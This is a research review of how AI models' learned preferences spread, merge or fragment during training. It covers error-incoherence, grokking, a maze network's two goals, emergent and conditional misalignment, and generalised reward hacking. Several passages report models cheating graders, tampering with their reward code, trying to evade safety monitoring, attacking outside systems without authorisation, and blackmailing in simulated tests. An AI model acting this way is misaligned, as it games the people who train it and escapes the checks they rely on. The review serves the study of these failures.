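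Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

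Changing how much a model is told to reason (its reasoning budget) is a better test of cause and effect. Larger budgets improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggested that extra reasoning may give a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. They also averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at each question, which reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging five attempts would reduce variance from 0.05 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 50% to 17%.

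Within the Qwen3 family, which ranged up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. On the science questions, models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for the same length, so size was a weaker predictor of error-incoherence than reasoning length.

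These results give limited support to Sohl-Dickstein's forecast that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. On hard questions, both bias and variance fell as the Qwen3 models grew, but bias fell faster. A larger model's answers to those questions therefore varied less than a smaller model's, even where its error-incoherence (the share of its error due to variance) was higher.

### A model with a single objective

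In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which describes a bowl in several dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. At each step, the optimiser moved a fixed distance downhill. The networks learned to predict the next step from the current position, and the researchers then let them follow their own predictions from new starting points.

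Larger networks came closer to the lowest point. But their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose with size. Hägele and colleagues interpreted this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The experiment is most useful here as a check on whether error-incoherence tracks the consolidation of preferences. The networks learned from examples of a single objective, so they had no separate preferences to merge or to switch between in different contexts, but their error-incoherence still rose with size. A rise in a language model's error-incoherence is therefore not evidence that its preferences are becoming more divided, and a fall would not show that they are merging.

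### Why errors are indirect evidence about preferences

A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its preferences. A model that has learned a wrong fact about a medicine will give the same wrong answer every time, so its error is entirely bias, while a model that doesn't know the fact may guess differently each time and produce variance. Both models might equally prefer to give the patient a correct answer.

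Repeating the same task also can't show whether preferences differ between contexts. An assistant that is brief about code and thorough about medicine would look consistent on every repeated question.

Critics have made related objections. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the experiments would not justify the Hot Mess paper's conclusions about future alignment even if the results had pointed the other way. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the conclusion, because a hypothesis unrelated to the models being tested could also explain the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

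Hägele and colleagues have since narrowed the wording of their claims. In their February 2026 summary, they wrote that "incoherence" increasingly dominates failures, while the current version of the paper calls the measure "error-incoherence". They acknowledge that they did not investigate why it rises, but they still predict that advanced AI systems will tend to fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. That prediction goes further than their experiments, in which they measured distance from a correct answer and did not look for goals the models might be pursuing.

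The safety questions come closest to testing preferences, because some ask what a model would choose for itself. When Hägele and colleagues let models answer these questions in their own words, the answers varied more in meaning on questions that prompted longer reasoning. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every attempt, so it may have no settled preference about disconnection. But the researchers measured variation by converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, so two answers that reached the same choice for different reasons would also count as different.

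## What happens to preferences as training goes on?

Further training can broaden a preference, limit it to certain contexts, or nearly erase it, even when the model's size stays the same. The result seems to depend more on the training's content than on its length, although few experiments vary length alone.

### Grokking

Ngo summed up value systematization as "grokking values", borrowing the word "grokking" from an experiment with very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks of about 400,000 weights to fill in the missing entries of tables. Each table showed the results of combining two numbers by a fixed rule, such as division modulo 97, in which results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show which numbers were larger or next to each other.

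In the best-known run, the network trained on half the equations for division. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, then rose to nearly perfect after about a million steps. The network had first memorised its examples and only much later learned something that also worked on the equations it hadn't seen.

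In these experiments, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as networks trained with most other changes. But the researchers left it out of the million-step run, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the overall size of the weights. In their account, a network with large weights can easily fit its training examples, but it will do well on new examples only once its weights are in a middle range, which can happen much later. Using this idea, they produced grokking in networks that handle images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on tables.

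Grokking shows that long training can replace many memorised answers with something more general, and the weight-decay argument for consolidation depends on this. However, the delay between memorising and generalising depends on data being scarce. When a network was trained on only 25% to 30% of a table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on training equations and unseen ones rose together. If the million-step run used the usual batches of 512 equations, it went through its 4,656 training examples about 110,000 times. Language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only a few times.

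A network can also grok a rule that depends on context. In one of the tables, the rule was to divide the first number by the second if the second was odd, and otherwise to subtract the second from the first. Networks learned to fill in missing entries of this table too. By analogy, an assistant could grok "brief on code, thorough on medicine" as readily as "help this user", if its rewards followed the first rule.

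No published work seems to demonstrate grokking for preferences. In 2023, *Value systematization* said there were no examples yet of AIs systematizing even their high-level beliefs, and called grokking perhaps the closest example.

### Two goals in one network

A maze-solving network gives more direct evidence about learned preferences. In 2023, Turner and five co-authors studied a network that other researchers had trained with rewards to reach cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earned about the same reward.

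Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then placed the cheese elsewhere. The network went to the cheese in some mazes, ignored it and went to the corner in others, and reached neither in a few. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and tried to predict which way the network would go. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time.

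One of those distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for how many steps the network would have to walk. At the same walking distance, cheese that was closer in a straight line, such as just behind a wall, attracted the network more. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, much as shard theory would predict. They found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

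The researchers also looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a grid of activity corresponding to the maze, seemed to track the cheese. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 activity values at that stage was often enough to send the network towards a location the researchers had chosen. But moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

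The experiment shows that reward for one outcome can leave a network with two preferences that depend on context. The internal evidence covers only the cheese, because the researchers didn't find a matching set of channels for the corner. One fixed rule that weighs both places by distance could also describe the behaviour, so having two goals doesn't by itself make the network incoherent. The study also doesn't show what longer training would do. Because the cheese was always near the corner, even a million more rounds would have put little pressure on the network to separate the goals or drop one.

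### How far narrow training spreads

In the maze, training did not determine which of two goals the network would pursue. Researchers later studied how far a tendency spreads when a language model is trained on only one kind of task. In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

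The disposition is broad but not universal. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-14B with bad medical advice and with risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to eight harmless, unrelated questions 15% of the time after the medical advice and 17% of the time after the financial advice.

What else is in the training data can determine whether misconduct spreads or stays tied to a context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. On the standard questions, the models looked almost entirely well behaved, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an added instruction that made the answer look like a piece of code:

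| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with the code cue | GPT-4.1, with the code cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the cue, the rates never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in any mixture up to 90%. With the cue, the misconduct was still more extreme than anything in the training examples. These models had learned a tendency toward many kinds of misconduct that few situations activated.

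The arithmetic from the two-context example explains how mixing could have this effect. Let the score for misconduct in context c be −4 + w + v_c, where w is shared by all contexts and v_c is specific to one. Before training, w and every v_c are 0, so the chance of misconduct is σ(−4), or about 2%, everywhere. Suppose that training on bad code raises the score for code to 3, a 95% chance of misconduct, while training on good answers in n other contexts holds their scores at −4. Each update changes w by the same amount as it changes the weight for its own context, so w always equals the sum of the specific weights. Solving for the shared weight gives

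w = 7 / (n + 2).

If the assistant trains only on code, n is 0, w is 3.5 and the chance of misconduct in an entirely new context is 38%. Adding good answers in one other context lowers that chance to 16%, and adding them in ten lowers it to 3%. The chance of misconduct on code stays at 95% throughout. Varied good examples can therefore limit how far a bad tendency spreads without removing it, and a test that never mentions code would miss it.

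Good examples have a different effect when they come after the bad ones instead of being mixed with them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful chats. Its misconduct fell to almost nothing on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the code cue, or about ten answers in 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In the mixtures, insecure code reinforced the tendency throughout training, whereas here nothing reinforced it during the second stage. Something similar seems to happen after reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that a model's misconduct still depended on context after later training with human feedback.

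A learned preference can depend on how an instruction is worded as much as on what it asks for, so the contexts that trigger it may not be the ones a person would pick out. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to imitate a notorious historical figure, but each training example carried an instruction that made an unexpected character seem appropriate. Seven of the ten resulting models adopted the persona in at most 1% of answers without the instruction, while the nine models in the analysis adopted it nearly every time with the instruction. Instructions that shared only a few words with the original could also bring out the persona, as could one with the opposite meaning, although the rates varied widely between training runs.

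Measurements inside a network may help forecast how far a tendency will spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on a question before training on narrow examples to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training and test questions. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that fitted the narrow examples equally well while spreading less misconduct.

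Some of what lets misconduct spread seems to exist before post-training. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the same harmful advice, then added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant. At its original strength, the change had almost no effect on answers to the unrelated questions. At about three times that strength, it produced misconduct at rates of up to 15.8%. They concluded that the base model already has what it needs to generalise from narrow bad advice to broad misconduct. This fits Turner's suggestion that networks learn most easily in terms of concepts they already have.

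### When models learn to cheat

Research on training that rewards cheating bears on Ngo's forecast that several preferences might merge into a preference for high reward. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models to exploit flawed scoring on tasks where cheating would do little harm. Successful cheating on tasks with serious consequences then rose from 28% to 78%. In a separate test, training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks where models had to evade oversight from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini, which would fit a forecast that more capable models generalise more broadly, though two models can't establish a trend. Cheating spread from low-harm to high-harm tasks, but the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the tendency may have been limited to tasks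 of that type.

The same kind of training can produce a broader tendency to cheat in one model family than in another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, keeping some types out of training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, once trained to cheat in some ways, readily cheated in others, but Alibaba's Qwen models cheated significantly more in new ways only when the prompt explicitly asked them to.

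How a model reaches the answers that training reinforces also matters. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and her colleagues instructed a model to cheat on coding problems, threw away every answer that did cheat, and trained models on the remaining 146 honest answers with the instruction removed. GPT-4o still cheated more after this training. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

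Turner counted this as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action as well as the action itself. A commenter pointed out that it tests a weaker claim, because the written reasoning was part of the text that the models learned to imitate. The training taught them directly to think about tests, which doesn't show that training strengthens whatever hidden computation produced an answer. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help separate the two claims, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

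The result also depended on how often a model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already cheated often, and training on the same honest answers made them cheat less. Even so, every model cheated more after this training than after training that left the instruction in place. One commenter expected that much longer training on the honest answers would bring cheating below its original rate, but nobody in the discussion reported trying it. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment shows a tendency growing stronger within its context but doesn't show whether it spreads to others.

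A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reversed the method. It generated answers under instructions that discouraged misconduct, then trained models on those answers as if the instructions had allowed misconduct. This prevented models from learning several kinds of misconduct that a flawed reward would otherwise have reinforced, including flattery and tampering with the code that scores them.

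The largest of these experiments produced a preference that was broad but depended on context. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus a large amount of reinforcement learning in 80 of Anthropic's production training environments, all of which they knew allowed cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model attacked outside systems to get the answers. It was also ready to change how its own reward was calculated, gave dangerous advice to please a grader, and repeatedly tried to avoid safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The checkpoint used to start this training never attacked systems without authorisation, so the attacks resulted from the training that followed.

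The model's misconduct looks more like the result of one consolidated preference than a set of separate tricks. It took very different forms, and the model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. But the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. A preference for satisfying graders can therefore apply across many subjects and still be inactive in an ordinary conversation.

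The result fits Ngo's example of preferences merging into "getting high reward", and also his warning that this aim is ill-defined when nobody is assigning rewards. It counts somewhat against Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce models that pursue reward, though his definition requires a model to reliably choose reward over completing the task. OpenAI defines reward-seeking more loosely: a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, whatever its reason for doing so. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader wants without special prompting. This shows that models use the concept of a grader during ordinary training, which could then reinforce it, but a model can think about its grader without making the grader's approval its main aim.

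### Measurements along the way

To test the forecast about longer training, researchers would need to save copies of one model at many points in a single long run and measure how well its preferences fit together in each. No published study seems to have done this, so the forecast lacks a direct test. The nearest evidence comes from Nutter and colleagues, who were studying how to insert beliefs into models with synthetic documents. To check for side effects, they gave models a survey of 500 items, fitted a Thurstonian model as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and calculated its decisiveness:

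decisiveness = average of |2P(x over y) − 1| over pairs of items.

This measure is 0 if every choice is a coin flip under the fitted model, and 1 if every choice is certain. The table shows it multiplied by 100, and the last column converts it into the average chance of choosing the favoured item.

| Model | Post-training | Decisiveness | Favoured item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba's own | 65.3 | 83% |
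| Qwen3-14B | 200,000 examples, by Nutter and colleagues | 17.6 | 59% |
| OLMo-3-32B | Instruct version | 61.3 | 81% |
| OLMo-3-32B | Think version | 33.2 | 67% |

The models in each pair have the same size and nearly the same pretraining, but their decisiveness differs by a factor of two to four, so size can't explain the differences. The Qwen comparison suggests that more post-training makes stated preferences firmer, since 200,000 examples are only a fraction of what a commercial developer would use. But the two versions also learned from different examples, so the amount of post-training may not be the cause. For OLMo, the format of the Think version may be partly responsible. The researchers suspected that this format had distorted their test of the model's beliefs, so they avoided comparing the Think version with others on that test.

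Further training can also make preferences less firm. When Nutter and colleagues trained the finished Qwen3-14B to believe a false fact, its decisiveness, a measure of how firmly it held its preferences, fell from 65.3 to 30.6 on average across five such facts. In copies saved between 25% and 38% of the way through these runs, the average was already 33.1, so about 93% of the fall had happened in roughly the first third of the training. These measurements track change within single runs, but the training was narrow fine-tuning that lasted one pass through a small dataset. They also don't show whether a few broad preferences could explain the model's other preferences.

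Training on the same documents had different effects at different stages. Nutter and colleagues trained copies of OLMo-3-32B on documents describing an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare, then applied the resulting changes to the finished Instruct version. Its decisiveness fell from 61.3 to between 31.9 and 44.2 when the change came from training the Instruct version itself or a copy from an earlier stage of post-training. When the change was learned before any post-training, decisiveness was 63.4, although the hidden concern showed less in the model's behaviour. Two models trained on the same material in a different order can therefore end up with different preferences, so the total length of training alone is a poor guide to what a model will prefer.

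Later stages can also weaken what earlier ones taught. Nutter and colleagues tested 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models that another team had trained on documents about good values before post-training. In a simulated test of whether a model would blackmail someone, the other team had recorded rates of 0% with these documents and 19% without them. Nutter and colleagues measured 31.5% with the documents and 37% without them after supervised post-training, and 32.5% and 45% after reinforcement learning. With 400 samples per model, the gap after supervised post-training could be due to chance, but the gap after reinforcement learning is probably real. The early training still made some difference, but it no longer prevented blackmail in this test. Under Ngo's conservatism, we would expect existing values to change slowly by default, but here ordinary post-training undid much of their effect.
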